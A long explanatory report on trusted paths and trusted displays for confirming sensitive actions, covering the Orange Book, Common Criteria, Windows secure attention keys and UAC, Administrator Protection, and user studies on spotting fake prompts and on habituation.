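# Trusted paths and trusted displays for confirming sensitive actions

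## What a trusted path is and the Orange Book that named it

A trusted path is a channel between a person and trusted code that other software on the same machine cannot imitate or alter. People need one when the computer they are using may be compromised and a mistake could do serious harm, such as when logging in, moving money, signing a contract or giving a program new permissions. The US Department of Defense made the idea a formal requirement in the 1980s, in its criteria for rating the security of computers. Engineers have since built versions of it into operating systems, bank card readers, phones and cryptocurrency hardware wallets.

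Ordinary software offers no such channel. Any program that can open a window can draw a copy of a bank's confirmation page in it, and a program with enough control over the machine can also read keystrokes and generate clicks. Designers of trusted paths therefore assume that malware may control the host, the computer or phone on which a person prepares an action.

### A payment of 250 euros

Suppose a user logs in to a bank's website on a laptop to send 250 euros to a landlord, and enters the landlord's account number and the amount. The browser is infected with malware, which criminals have used in this way against real online banks. When the user presses send, the malware changes the order to 2,500 euros and a different account. The bank's server replies with a confirmation page for 2,500 euros, but the malware rewrites that page too, so the screen still shows 250 euros to the landlord.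 The user reads it carefully, finds nothing wrong and confirms.

The password does not help, because the attack doesn't involve stealing it. The real user typed it into the real site while the malware waited. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) defined a Trojan horse as a useful program with hidden functions that "surreptitiously exploit the legitimate authorizations of the invoking process", which is a fair description of this malware. A longer password or a fingerprint at login would change nothing, because both establish who is at the keyboard. The bank already has that right, but it is wrong about what the person agreed to.

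The encrypted connection doesn't help either, because the malware alters the order before the browser encrypts it and alters the reply after the browser decrypts it. The bank receives an order for 2,500 euros that was properly encrypted in transit. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal agencies, describes encryption as protecting information during transmission and has a separate control for changes made "during preparation for transmission".

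The Common Criteria (2022), an international catalogue of security requirements for IT products, distinguish a trusted channel, which connects one trusted product to another, from a trusted path, which connects a person to the product. The payment has something like a trusted channel but no trusted path. The catalogue describes both of the resulting harms in general terms. Untrusted applications can show the user false information that leads to a damaging action, and afterwards nobody can reliably assign responsibility for it. In this example, the bank's records show that the user ordered the payment of 2,500 euros.

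### The terms, applied to the payment

The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. One such guarantee is that money leaves an account only for the payee and amount that the user read. On an ordinary laptop, the trusted computing base for that guarantee includes the browser, its extensions, the operating system and the drivers for the screen and keyboard. Together these contain many millions of lines of code, and one bad extension is enough to break the guarantee. Most trusted path designs are meant to make the trusted computing base smaller.

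A *trusted display* is a screen, or part of one, on which only trusted code can draw the prompt. In the example it would have shown 2,500 euros and a stranger's account number, because the malware could not draw over it. *Trusted input* is a button, touch surface or sensor that software on the host cannot operate or simulate. Neither is much use alone, because malware could click OK itself if only the display were trusted, and could show the user a false amount before they pressed the button if only the input were trusted.

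*Binding* means that an approval is valid only for the exact action shown. Without it, the malware can still let the trusted display show the user's real order for 250 euros, let the user approve it, and then attach that approval to the order for 2,500. The usual remedy is to compute the approval, as a digital signature or a short code, from the amount and the payee. If the malware changes either one, the approval no longer matches the order and the bank rejects it.

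*What you see is what you sign* is the requirement that the content displayed and the content signed are the same. A device fails to meet it if it signs the whole payment order but shows only the amount. Malware could then leave the 250 alone and change the account number, and the signature would still be valid. Even a device that meets the requirement can't ensure that the user is checking against the right account number. If the malware had earlier altered the landlord's e-mail, the trusted display would correctly show the thief's account number, and it would match the one in the e-mail.

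The bank is the *relying party*, the service that receives an approval and decides whether to act on it. It receives only data, so malware that had copied the user's signing key could produce a valid signature for 2,500 euros with no screen or person involved. *Attestation* is signed evidence, from hardware or its maker, about where a key is or what code is running. The bank could use it to check that the signing key belongs to a device that displays an order and waits for a press before it signs.

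The last term, *habituation*, is the fall in a user's attention to a prompt as it is repeated. A user who has approved forty correct payments on a trusted display may press the button on the forty-first without reading that it is for 2,500 euros. Every technical part of the system has worked, and the bank cannot tell this approval from a careful one by its signature and attestation.

### The Orange Book

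The Department of Defense's criteria, better known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, came out of a military problem with shared computers. Lipner, one of the document's reviewers, traces the problem to the late 1960s in his 2015 history, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Defence agencies were then moving from machines locked in vaults to machines with many simultaneous users. By 1970 the Air Force's airlift command wanted to process classified information on mainframes that people without a security clearance also used. After a decade of research projects, several of them cancelled, the Department decided to publish criteria and have computer makers submit commercial products for rating.

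The first edition of the Orange Book appeared in August 1983. The Department of Defense reissued it as a standard in December 1985 and made it mandatory for its own security evaluations of systems that handle classified and other sensitive information. The criteria sort systems into four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest), and divide C and B further into classes. Each class adds requirements to those of the class below. Division C covers systems in which users decide who to share their files with. Division B adds mandatory controls, under which the system labels information by its classification and enforces the labels regardless of what users want.

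The table shows where the trusted path enters. The last column adds up the yearly figures that Lipner gives for completed evaluations.

| Class | Name | Trusted path requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | Minimal Protection | None | No figure |
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | None | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | None | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | None | 28 |
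| B2 | Structured Protection | For login, started by the user | 6 |
| B3 | Security Domains | For any occasion that needs a certain connection | 5 |
| A1 | Verified Design | As in B3 | 4 |

For class B2, the Department of Defense required "a trusted communication path between itself and user for initial login and authentication", where "itself" is the trusted computing base. Communication over this path had to be "initiated exclusively by a user". This second requirement matters more because it protects against fake login screens. On a shared terminal, someone can leave a program running that displays a fake login screen and collects the next person's password. If the real prompt appears only after the user takes a step that ordinary programs cannot intercept, users cannot trust a login screen that is already showing, but they can take the step anyway to get the real one.

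B2's trusted path, though, protected only the moment when the tenant typed the password, which was never the weak point. The class also required the system to notify a user immediately whenever the security level of the session changed, but it did not require the notice to be sent over the trusted path, so under that wording a program could imitate it.

B3 widened the requirement in two ways. The path had to be available whenever "a positive TCB-to-user connection is required", such as at login or a change of security level (TCB stands for trusted computing base). Changing security level is a consequential act in the middle of a session, and is the nearest thing in the document to confirming a payment. The TCB could now also open the path itself, without waiting for the user. The path also had to be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths".

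These changes probably belong together. Under B2, users know the prompt is genuine because they summoned it. Once the machine can start the exchange, users lose that cue, and something in the prompt itself has to replace it. The glossary gives the strongest form of the standard, that the mechanism "cannot be imitated by untrusted software". The path must be unmistakable, but the criteria do not prescribe any test of whether a person at a terminal recognises the real prompt. They prescribe testing by specialists who study the design and code and look for flaws.

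Few products met these requirements. Of the 76 evaluations in the table, 15 were at B2 or above, and some products account for more than one. Lipner reports that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached that level. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and gave it away to a security consultancy, and Digital Equipment cancelled its most secure system in 1990 for lack of a market. A 1987 federal policy required agencies handling national security information to use class C2 systems, which did not require a trusted path.

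Lipner blames weak demand for high-security systems and adds that commercial customers had no use for mandatory controls. The criteria had no rating for a system with a trusted path but no classification labels, so a bank that might have liked a trusted path would have had to take the labels too. Lipner's account is therefore not evidence that anyone considered the trusted path itself and rejected it.

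### The requirement in current standards

The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s, include the trusted path as a component named FTP_TRP.1. It requires a path between a person and the product's security functions that is logically separate from every other path and lets each side be sure who or what is at the other end. Whoever writes a product's security specification chooses whether the users are local or remote, whether the user or the product may open the path, whether the path protects data against modification, disclosure or both, and whether it serves only login or other functions too.

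The component is more flexible than the B3 clause but weaker in one respect. A path for remote users can plausibly be an administrator's encrypted session from a laptop, and malware on that laptop could still falsify what the screen shows, as in the rent example. ISO published the newest edition of the catalogue, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May 2026, but the wording quoted here comes from the 2022 edition.

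NIST keeps the older distinction between a prompt that the user opens and one that the system opens. Its control SC-11, titled Trusted Path, requires a physically or logically isolated path that users can invoke, at least for authentication and re-authentication. Each organization chooses what other functions the path should serve, so a bank could add payments. An optional enhancement, SC-11(1), lets the system open the path and requires that it be "irrefutably distinguishable from other communications paths". NIST gives two examples: an area of the display that other applications cannot access, which is in effect a trusted display, or an identifier that they cannot spoof. The most recent revision of the catalogue, Release 5.2.0, which NIST issued on 27 August 2025, did not change SC-11.

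### Five questions

Confirmation schemes differ so much in hardware and purpose that their makers' descriptions are hard to compare. Answering the same five questions about each scheme makes the schemes comparable.

1. How does the user reach the genuine prompt? In class B2 the user always makes the first move. A prompt that can appear unasked leaves the user to judge it by its looks.
2. Who draws the prompt? In the payment example the browser did, and the malware controlled the browser. The smaller the trusted computing base behind the prompt, the fewer places an attacker has to work from.
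3. Who can answer it? A physical button on a separate device takes a person, or at least someone with a hand on it. Any program that can generate clicks can answer a dialog box on the host.
4. What does the binding cover? An approval may be good for a whole session, for one login, for an amount, or for one amount to one payee. Only the last of these would have saved the rent. The Orange Book's trusted-path clauses contain no rule on the matter.
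5. What proof does the relying party receive? For the altered payment the bank had a request from a logged-in session and nothing else. A stronger scheme would send a signature over the order, and a stronger one still would add attestation of the device that signed. The Orange Book's authors had no need to ask, since the computer that showed the prompt was also the one that carried out the request.

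## Secure attention keys and the Windows secure desktop

A secure attention key is a key or key combination that the operating system intercepts and that always brings up the genuine prompt. It is the simplest way to meet the Orange Book's class B2 requirement for a path that only the user can open. Windows uses Ctrl+Alt+Del. Windows also shows prompts that the user didn't request, such as when a program tries to change the system. It protects these by showing them on a separate screen called the secure desktop, which gives the user a different assurance than a secure attention key does.

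### Login spoofing

B2's trusted path defends against login spoofing, in which an attacker leaves a fake login screen running on a shared terminal. Once the program has the password, it prints an error message and exits, and the real prompt appears. The victim logs in on the second attempt and assumes the first failed because of a typing mistake.

The attack no longer needs a shared terminal or malicious software outside the browser. Lennart Poettering, the lead developer of systemd, which starts and supervises most Linux systems, described a current version in *Here's the 7th post highlighting key new features of the upcoming v257* (2024). A website opens in a full-screen browser window and shows a copy of the computer's login screen. Someone returning to the desk types the password without much thought, and the page sends it to the attacker.

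### What happens when the user presses the key

The general sequence is the same on every system that has an attention key.

1. The user presses the combination before typing anything else, whatever the screen shows.
2. The keystroke reaches the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and decides which program receives each key. The kernel recognises the combination and acts on it, whatever program is in front.
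3. The kernel takes the screen and keyboard away from the programs that were using them. Depending on the system, it kills them, suspends them or switches to a display that they cannot reach.
4. The genuine login program appears and has the screen and keyboard to itself.

Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows, uses Ctrl+Alt+Del as its secure attention key. Its designers chose a combination that applications had no use for, because it restarted the PCs of the time. A system process called Winlogon claims the combination during startup, before any user's program runs, and Windows does not let another program take it over. When the user presses it, Windows switches the display and keyboard to a desktop that belongs to Winlogon. Any fake login program keeps running on the old desktop, where nobody can see it or type into it.

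A fake sign-in screen can avoid these protections by showing a password box immediately, which works if the user types a password without first pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del. Companies can make Windows require Ctrl+Alt+Del at every sign-in, which at least gives employees daily practice. Most home PCs go straight to the password or PIN, so a missing Ctrl+Alt+Del step wouldn't seem unusual to their owners.

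*Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling* (Morton, 2001), part of the kernel's documentation, describes the key on Linux as "an undefeatable way of killing all programs which could be masquerading as login applications". Morton adds that users must learn to press it before they log in. On a PC keyboard, the built-in sequence is Alt+SysRq+K, which works only if the kernel was built with support for it. Morton tells readers not to use this sequence and recommends that the administrator assign a key combination instead.

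Poettering disputes that the Linux secure attention key is undefeatable. The key kills every process that has the console (the text screen and keyboard) open. This can include the system's first process, which supervises all the others and sometimes opens the console to print a status message. If the user presses the key at that moment, the whole machine goes down. The systemd developers shortened the time that process holds the console open, which makes the crash rarer but still possible. A more serious fault for security is that an attacker with access to the console can open it again after the kernel has killed the first fake login program.

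Version 257 of systemd, released in December 2024, has a replacement that doesn't kill any processes. As Poettering describes it, a background service called logind always watches the keyboard for Ctrl+Alt+Shift+Esc, whichever user's session is in front. When someone presses the keys, logind sends a message to the display manager, the program that runs the graphical login screen, which then switches back to that screen. Users must therefore trust logind and the display manager as well as the kernel, which was all the older key needed. The display manager must also act on the message. GNOME's does, but on a system where it doesn't, pressing the keys has no visible effect, and the user still can't tell whether the screen in front of them is genuine.

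### A Windows elevation, step by step

Login is the easy case, because users know when they want to log in. User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, handles requests that come from programs. It prompts the user before a program gains the power to change the system, a step Microsoft calls elevation.

Windows attaches an access token to every running program. The token lists the user, the user's groups and the associated privileges, and Windows checks it whenever the program tries to open a file or change a setting. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two tokens. According to Microsoft, the administrators group is enabled in the full token and marked deny-only in the restricted one, which means that membership in the group can be used to deny a program access but not to grant it. The user's desktop starts with the restricted token, and so does everything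 opened from it.

Suppose a user opens an installer that its maker has marked as needing administrator rights. Windows reads the mark before running the program. Instead of starting the installer, it passes the request to a system service, which launches a small program to draw the prompt. Choosing "Run as administrator" from a menu has the same effect on a program without the mark.

Windows switches to the secure desktop before it shows the prompt. A desktop in Windows is a container for windows, and a program can draw on, or send clicks and keystrokes to, only the desktop it runs on. Only processes that run as the system itself can run on the secure desktop, which Windows also uses for the Ctrl+Alt+Del screen. The dimmed windows behind the prompt are a still picture of the user's desktop.

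An administrator then clicks Yes or No. A standard user needs someone with an administrator's password. *User Account Control* (2008), a post on Microsoft's Engineering Windows 7 blog by Ben Fathi, then the vice president in charge of the core of Windows, gives the example of a parent approving software on a child's account. If the request is approved, the service starts the installer with the full token. Programs already running gain no rights. The new process keeps its rights until it exits and can pass them to any program it starts.

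The prompt names a program and its publisher, but the user's approval covers whatever that program goes on to do. James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, points out that the named program need not correspond to the operation about to take place. A bank that worked this way would ask customers to approve its payment software without showing them the amount or payee.

### A protected prompt that proves nothing about itself

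Fathi says the secure desktop exists because malware imitates the UAC window to get the user to click yes. On an ordinary desktop, a program could cover the text of a genuine prompt with a harmless question, leaving only the Yes button showing, or try to press the button itself. The secure desktop prevents both, so the user sees the prompt as Windows drew it and the click comes from the user's own mouse.

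The same program can still fake a secure desktop by taking a picture of the screen, dimming it, filling the display with it and drawing a copy of the prompt on top. As with the prompts that class B3 let the system open, the user has done nothing to summon the prompt, so no missing step reveals the fake. Pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del proves to the user that the next screen is genuine. The secure desktop protects a genuine prompt from interference once it is up, but it doesn't show the user that the prompt is genuine.

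The harm a fake prompt can do depends on what the real one requires. If the real prompt requires only a click on Yes or No, a fake is almost useless, because clicking a picture of a button doesn't make Windows issue a full token. If it requires a password, the fake collects the password, as in login spoofing. Standard users are therefore more exposed to imitation than administrators, although they are better protected in most other respects.

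An administrator can combine the secure attention key with the secure desktop by turning on a Windows policy called "Require trusted path for credential entry". Windows then tells the user to press Ctrl+Alt+Del before it shows the password box. The policy is off by default, and it adds a step to every such prompt. A fake prompt can still omit that step, but a trained user can check for it.

### The Windows 7 levels

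Vista had one normal setting, in which nearly every elevation produced a prompt. Windows 7, which followed in 2009, let users choose among four.

| Windows 7 level | What an administrator sees | Where the prompt appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always notify | A prompt for programs that need full rights and for the user's own changes to Windows settings | Secure desktop |
| Default | A prompt for programs, and none for most changes to Windows settings | Secure desktop |
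| Default without dimming | The same prompts as the default | Ordinary desktop |
| Never notify | No prompt | Nowhere |

At the third level the prompt appears among other windows. Another program can draw over it or beside it, so the user can no longer rely on the text. A separate mechanism, integrity levels, still stops an ordinary program from clicking the button, because it bars less trusted programs from sending input to more trusted ones. Windows makes exceptions for accessibility tools such as screen readers, which have to operate other programs' windows, so the protection depends on controlling which programs get that exception. Some organizations accept the risk because a support technician sharing the user's screen may be unable to see or operate a prompt on the secure desktop.

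The default level gave up more security than the third did, and far more people use it. To cut the number of prompts, Microsoft let selected Windows programs elevate automatically, so Windows gives them the full token without asking the user. Malware running with the restricted token can open these programs too, and Project Zero reports that in some cases attackers could repurpose them to gain administrator rights without any prompt. Forshaw cites a public catalogue of 81 techniques for getting past UAC. Microsoft has closed some of them, but others still work on current versions of Windows 11. The secure desktop doesn't stop these attacks, because the prompt it protects never appears.

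Testers found a related fault during the Windows 7 beta in early 2009. The default UAC level did not prompt for changes to Windows settings, and the UAC level was one of those settings, so a program could turn the prompts off without triggering one. Microsoft's DeVaan replied in *Update on UAC* that the reports did not describe a vulnerability because nobody had shown a way for malware to get onto a PC without the user's consent. Users objected, and within days Microsoft agreed to require a prompt for changing the level.

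### What people did with the prompts

In October 2008, while the Windows 7 levels were still being designed, Fathi published some of the data that customers had agreed to send to Microsoft. In Vista's first months, 50 per cent of sessions (the time from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours) contained at least one UAC prompt. With Vista's first service pack, the share fell to 33 per cent. The number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell by 78 per cent, from 775,312 to 168,149, as software makers stopped demanding administrator rights that their programs did not need.

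Windows accounted for about 40 per cent of the prompts. Windows components made up 17 of the fifty most frequent sources in the original Vista and 29 in the service pack, because outside companies had fixed their programs faster. This made it appealing to let Windows programs elevate automatically. Microsoft redesigned some of its components to need fewer rights, but exempting components from the prompts was quicker.

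Consumers with administrator accounts approved 89 per cent of prompts in Vista and 91 per cent after the service pack. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit, but the figures alone do not establish that. Most prompts follow something the user has just chosen to do, such as installing a program, so a careful user with a clean computer might approve nearly all of them. The approval rate rose slightly as prompts became rarer, which is weak evidence against blaming the number of prompts alone, though the remaining prompts may also have been more legitimate.

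The same post has stronger evidence from laboratory tests. Only 13 per cent of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a Vista prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. The figure rose to 83 per cent with new designs for Windows 7. Fathi does not give the number of participants in either study or say whether the tasks were the same, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both figures measure whether people understood the prompt in a usability test, not whether they would refuse a bad one at home.

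For *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (SOUPS 2010), Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov combined a user study with contextual interviews about how people actually use their computers. All 45 participants, who used Windows Vista or Windows 7, worked in an administrator account. The researchers judged that 69 per cent did not apply the UAC approach correctly, and found that 91 per cent were unaware of the benefits of low-privilege accounts or the risks of high-privilege ones.

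A sample of 45 cannot represent all Windows users, but the finding on accounts fits Microsoft's data. Fathi reported that 75 per cent of machines had a single account with full administrator rights. So the typical person answering a UAC prompt was an administrator who only had to click, and who probably didn't know there was another way to use the computer. Laboratory experiments have since studied how people respond to imitated prompts and how habituation affects their responses.

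### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft responded to the bypasses by saying that UAC had never been a security boundary. It uses that term for a line it undertakes to defend, where any way across counts as a vulnerability and gets fixed. In Microsoft's July 2009 article *User Account Control*, Mark Russinovich, one of the company's most senior engineers, argued that the main purpose of elevation was convenience, even though Windows switches to another desktop for the prompt. By his account, UAC was meant to get software makers to write programs that run without administrator rights, and the prompts were meant to make that bearable for people who still occasionally needed those rights.

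In Project Zero's slightly different account of the history, Forshaw writes that the design soon proved not to be a hard boundary and that Microsoft then "downgraded it to a security feature". Either way, the restricted and full tokens belong to one user, with one set of files and settings, so malware that has no access to the secure desktop can still alter something that the approved program will later load. The user's genuine Yes then gives the malware that program's rights.

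Years earlier, Forshaw had noticed a Windows quirk that might lead to a UAC bypass, but he did not report it because he saw no point when UAC was not classified as a security boundary. Users could not tell from the prompt that UAC was not a boundary. A screen that dims and blocks every other program looks like a serious security measure, and Fathi had told them in his post that reading the prompts carefully could bring "a definite security benefit".

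### Administrator protection in Windows 11

Administrator protection is Microsoft's attempt to build a version of UAC that resists bypasses. It changes three things that the bypasses relied on. Windows creates a hidden administrator account with separate files and settings and uses it only for the approved program, so the user's own account no longer holds full rights. Microsoft says that Windows destroys the token when that program ends. Windows also no longer elevates programs automatically, so every elevation requires the user's approval.

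The prompt also asks for Windows Hello, the sign-in system that uses a PIN, fingerprint or face, instead of a click on Yes. This input is harder for software to supply, and it shows that the account holder, or someone who knows the PIN, is present. As with password prompts, it also gives attackers slightly more reason to imitate the prompt, because a fake window could record a typed PIN. The fake window would get nothing useful from a fingerprint, though, and a Hello PIN works only on the machine where the user set it up.

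The binding has not improved, since the user still approves a program rather than a specific action. As in the Orange Book's systems, no remote party needs proof of the approval. According to Microsoft, Windows can log each approval or refusal with the user, the program's name and location, and the method of authentication. The log is stored on the same machine, so it is most useful to a company that copies such records elsewhere.

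#### What reviewers found

SpecterOps' *Administrator Protection Review* (2025), by a firm that specialises in simulating attacks on company networks, called the feature "a thin wrapper around a separate account". Its tests of a preview version in the first half of 2025 found that some existing UAC bypasses still worked.

Forshaw examined a preview version at Microsoft's invitation and found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently. Some were old UAC problems with published test cases, and others were mistakes in the new code. The one he describes at length came from five Windows behaviours that each had a reason to exist but together let a limited program interfere with an elevated one. It involved the old quirk he had left unreported, which only the new feature made practical to exploit. Microsoft fixed all nine, some before the release and some in later security updates.

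He thinks the feature improves on ordinary UAC, provided Microsoft turns it on by default, but that the company was too cautious in adapting UAC instead of replacing it. As a result, Microsoft inherited almost 20 years of unfixed bypasses, each of which now had to count as a vulnerability. Another bypass came to light after his review. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a high-severity flaw that let an attacker who already had an account on the machine get past the protection. The entry, from June 2026, lists the Windows builds that contain the fix.

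#### Where it stands in 2026

Microsoft released the feature in an optional update in October 2025 but had disabled it by 1 December because of an application compatibility problem. It returned on 27 August 2026 in another optional update, for Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2. In *The August 2026 Windows non-security preview update is now available* (2026), Microsoft told administrators that the feature is off by default and that they can enable it through Microsoft's management tools. IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren*, a German trade article, reports that the regular monthly updates then delivered it to all devices, still switched off. Microsoft's recommended security settings for companies, which many apply as a package, do switch it on.

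Microsoft also changed its description of Administrator Protection. Its documentation in April 2026 still called the feature "a new security boundary" and promised to fix any reported security bugs. Brink's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* reproduces the August release notes, which state that the feature "isn't classified as a formal security boundary". Microsoft may keep fixing bypasses, as it did with Forshaw's nine. But the promise was the main difference from UAC, where bypasses stayed open for years, and the new wording leaves it unclear how Microsoft will handle the next one a researcher reports.

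Compatibility is the other obstacle. In April, Microsoft advised against using the feature on machines that need Hyper-V or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which run other operating systems inside Windows. According to IT-Administrator, Microsoft has confirmed that people without administrator rights may be unable to connect by Remote Desktop to a computer with the protection turned on.

On the forum where Brink published his tutorial, one user reported that background services from AMD and Logitech triggered elevation prompts at every login, and another reported the same of Intel's graphics software. These are a few anecdotes from early adopters, and the companies can fix their programs, as others did after Vista. Until they do, these users will face prompts at each login for programs they did not start, which can train them to approve without reading. Forshaw expects malware to keep gaining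 administrator rights even if every silent method is blocked, because it can still push a user into accepting a genuine prompt. He advises against ever running as an administrator, under any version of UAC.

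## Experiments on whether people can tell genuine prompts from imitations

Microsoft's figures on how often people approved UAC prompts cover genuine prompts, so they don't show how people respond to fake ones. Researchers have measured this by showing imitations to people who thought they were testing a bank, a game or an app, and counting how many typed a password. The share ranged from about 4 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the prompt and the information participants had to judge it by.

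### Missing signs at a bank's website

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, studied a bank whose customers each chose a picture when they enrolled. The site showed the picture above the password box, and the bank told customers not to log in without it. A forger who does not know the picture cannot show it, so the picture was meant to provide some of the protection of a trusted display at low cost.

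The 67 participants were customers of the bank, mostly students, and none was studying computer science. Each sat alone at a laptop and looked up account details such as the date of the last statement, logging in again for each task. The researchers first removed the signs of an encrypted connection, the "https" and the lock icon. All 63 participants whose behaviour they could verify entered their passwords. Next they replaced the picture with a notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, and 58 of 60 entered their passwords. Finally they replaced the login page with a full-page browser warning, and 30 of 57 clicked past it and logged in.

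Some participants used their own accounts, and the rest played a customer with a test account. Those using their own accounts were more careful about the warning page: 8 of 22 continued past it, compared with 22 of 35 role players. They were hardly more careful about the picture, and 23 of 25 logged in without it. Telling some of the role players that their character worried about security made no measurable difference.

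The clues always came in the same order, so the results don't establish which one works best. Three people refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns. They may have been among the most careful customers, though the result for the picture would barely change even if all three had taken part and refused to log in. The upgrade notice also explained why the picture was missing, as a real attacker would. One participant ignored the browser warning because the right picture appeared afterwards, so the picture reassured someone whom the warning might have stopped.

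In *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images*, a later online study with 482 users, 73 per cent entered their password after the researchers removed the picture and its caption, compared with 97 per cent in the earlier study. Paying participants more and drawing more attention to security did not change the result.

These pictures are weaker than a trusted display, because an attacker who relays traffic between the customer and the real bank can fetch the picture and show it. The experiments are still relevant to trusted paths because they test whether people notice that something is missing, which the Windows policy of requiring Ctrl+Alt+Del before a password also depends on.

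### Web pages that imitate the operating system

*Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2012) comes closest to testing a fake UAC prompt. The researchers paid 504 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to review three online games. Two of the games were real, but the researchers secretly ran the third site. It displayed a message that the player needed to install Silverlight or QuickTime, then drew a copy of the operating system's password window inside the web page.

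Trying the passwords on participants' computers would have been a crime, so the researchers used a survey to ask whether they were real. The page sent the researchers only the number of characters typed. The survey asked anyone who said the password wasn't real for permission to look at it, which discouraged lying. Of the 142 people who had typed something, 95 said it was their real password.

| Imitated window | Participants | Gave their real password |
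| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows UAC prompt | 192 | 57 (30%) |
| Ordinary Windows password window | 93 | 17 (18%) |
| Mac password window, after a fake installer message | 101 | 8 (8%) |
| Mac password window alone | 92 | 4 (4%) |

The table leaves out a small group of Windows users whom the researchers did not ask to enlarge their browser windows. Omitting this request made no clear difference. The researchers had put more work into the Windows copies, so they warn against concluding that Mac users are safer. They repeated one of the UAC versions six months later with 199 new participants, and 41 of them (21 per cent) gave real passwords.

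The fake UAC prompt did not dim the screen, because the researchers could have dimmed only the browser's part of it and thought that would look odd. The 57 people who typed their passwords did so without seeing a dimmed screen, the most visible sign of the secure desktop. A few participants caught the fake because they knew that UAC on their own computers did not ask for a password.

Participants who refused to type a password had not necessarily spotted the fake. The researchers asked 356 of them why they had refused. Of these, 173 ticked that the window might be trying to steal the password, and 209 ticked that the software might harm the computer. The software supposedly came from the company that made their operating system, so many of them were wrongly suspicious of the software rather than the password window.

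None of these participants had a trusted path, so the experiment shows how badly people judge a prompt by its looks but doesn't test how well they would use an attention key. For evidence on attention keys, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point to a field study in which Libonati, McCune and Reiter tested secure attention sequences for web logins. No design came close to being foolproof, although the participants knew they were being tested and had incentives to protect their passwords. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues argue that even such studies are too short, because a ritual works only once people have practised it for a long time, and a designer would have to deploy it widely before finding out whether it resists attack.

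### Personal images on phones

Personal images seem to work better in phone apps. In *Personalized Security Indicators to Detect Application Phishing Attacks in Mobile Platforms* (2015), Marforio, Masti and colleagues recruited people at their university to try a fictional bank's app on their own phones. Some participants chose a photo for the app to display at each login, and the researchers told them not to log in without it. The 221 people who finished did one banking task on each of the first three days. On the seventh day, the app imitated an attack in which a malicious app comes to the front and shows a copy of the login screen.

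All 56 people without a photo entered their passwords, which was almost inevitable because their fake screen was identical to the real one. Of the 165 people with a photo, 82 noticed and stopped. The fake screen left out the photo for one group, and 30 of 55 stopped. It showed a second group a different photo from the same phone, and 23 of 56 stopped. It showed a third group a message that technical problems prevented the app from displaying the photo, and 29 of 54 stopped. The differences between these groups are small enough to be due to chance.

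Half of the participants stopped, far more than the 3 per cent at the bank's website. Marforio and colleagues suggest that a phone's login screen has so few elements that a photo stands out. The participants had chosen their photos only a week earlier and had logged in just a few times, so they had little time to get out of the habit of checking them. Some who saw that the photo was wrong went ahead because the money was fictional, which would make the result too pessimistic. Others thought it was a temporary bug, as real customers would too.

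A photo protects only people who chose it in the genuine app, because malware already on the phone could collect it during setup. Marforio and colleagues therefore combined the photo with an attention key. The user presses the home button twice to start a trusted program, which checks the installed app against a measurement from the bank before the user picks the photo. The user needs the attention key only once, because the photo identifies the genuine app at later logins.

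A 2015 experiment with an emulated Android phone tested a stronger indicator, which showed the app's verified developer in the bar at the bottom of the screen, next to a small picture the user had chosen. Participants opened the Facebook app four times, and twice an identical copy covered it. In one attack the copy filled the whole screen and drew its own bar with the wrong picture. Of 99 people using ordinary Android, 19 per cent spotted the simpler attack and 17 per cent the full-screen one. Among 93 people who had the indicator but no explanation of it, the figures were 65 and 76 per cent. Warning a third group about attacks made little further difference.

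These participants had to say after each visit whether the app was genuine, which is a strong hint to look. They had also chosen their pictures minutes earlier. Other researchers later found that malware without special privileges could defeat the indicator and steal passwords, so the experiment is better evidence of how well people notice the indicator than of how secure that design is.

Recent studies of related prompts are smaller. Kiakolaie's 2024 bachelor's thesis tested a way to help people detect malicious overlays in online banking. It worked for most participants, but detection tended to fall with age and some found the method mentally demanding. In *Improving Mobile Security with Visual Trust Indicators for Smishing Detection*, Zare, Faklaris and colleagues asked 30 people about icons that mark text messages as trustworthy. Participants preferred simple coloured icons, but this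 does not show that the icons would stop them from being fooled.

In all the experiments with fake password prompts, the participants had just started the task that led to the prompt. The results may not carry over to prompts that an AI agent raises while working alone, because the person then has less idea of what to expect.

### How fast attention falls, and what slows it

Experiments with fake prompts test whether people can recognise the genuine one, but habituation also affects whether they read it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas of the brain dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which change appearance each time they are shown, for example by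 turning red, gaining a symbol or zooming in.

A single session in a scanner doesn't represent daily life well. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, followed participants over five days. The changing warning kept its advantage throughout. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, report that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

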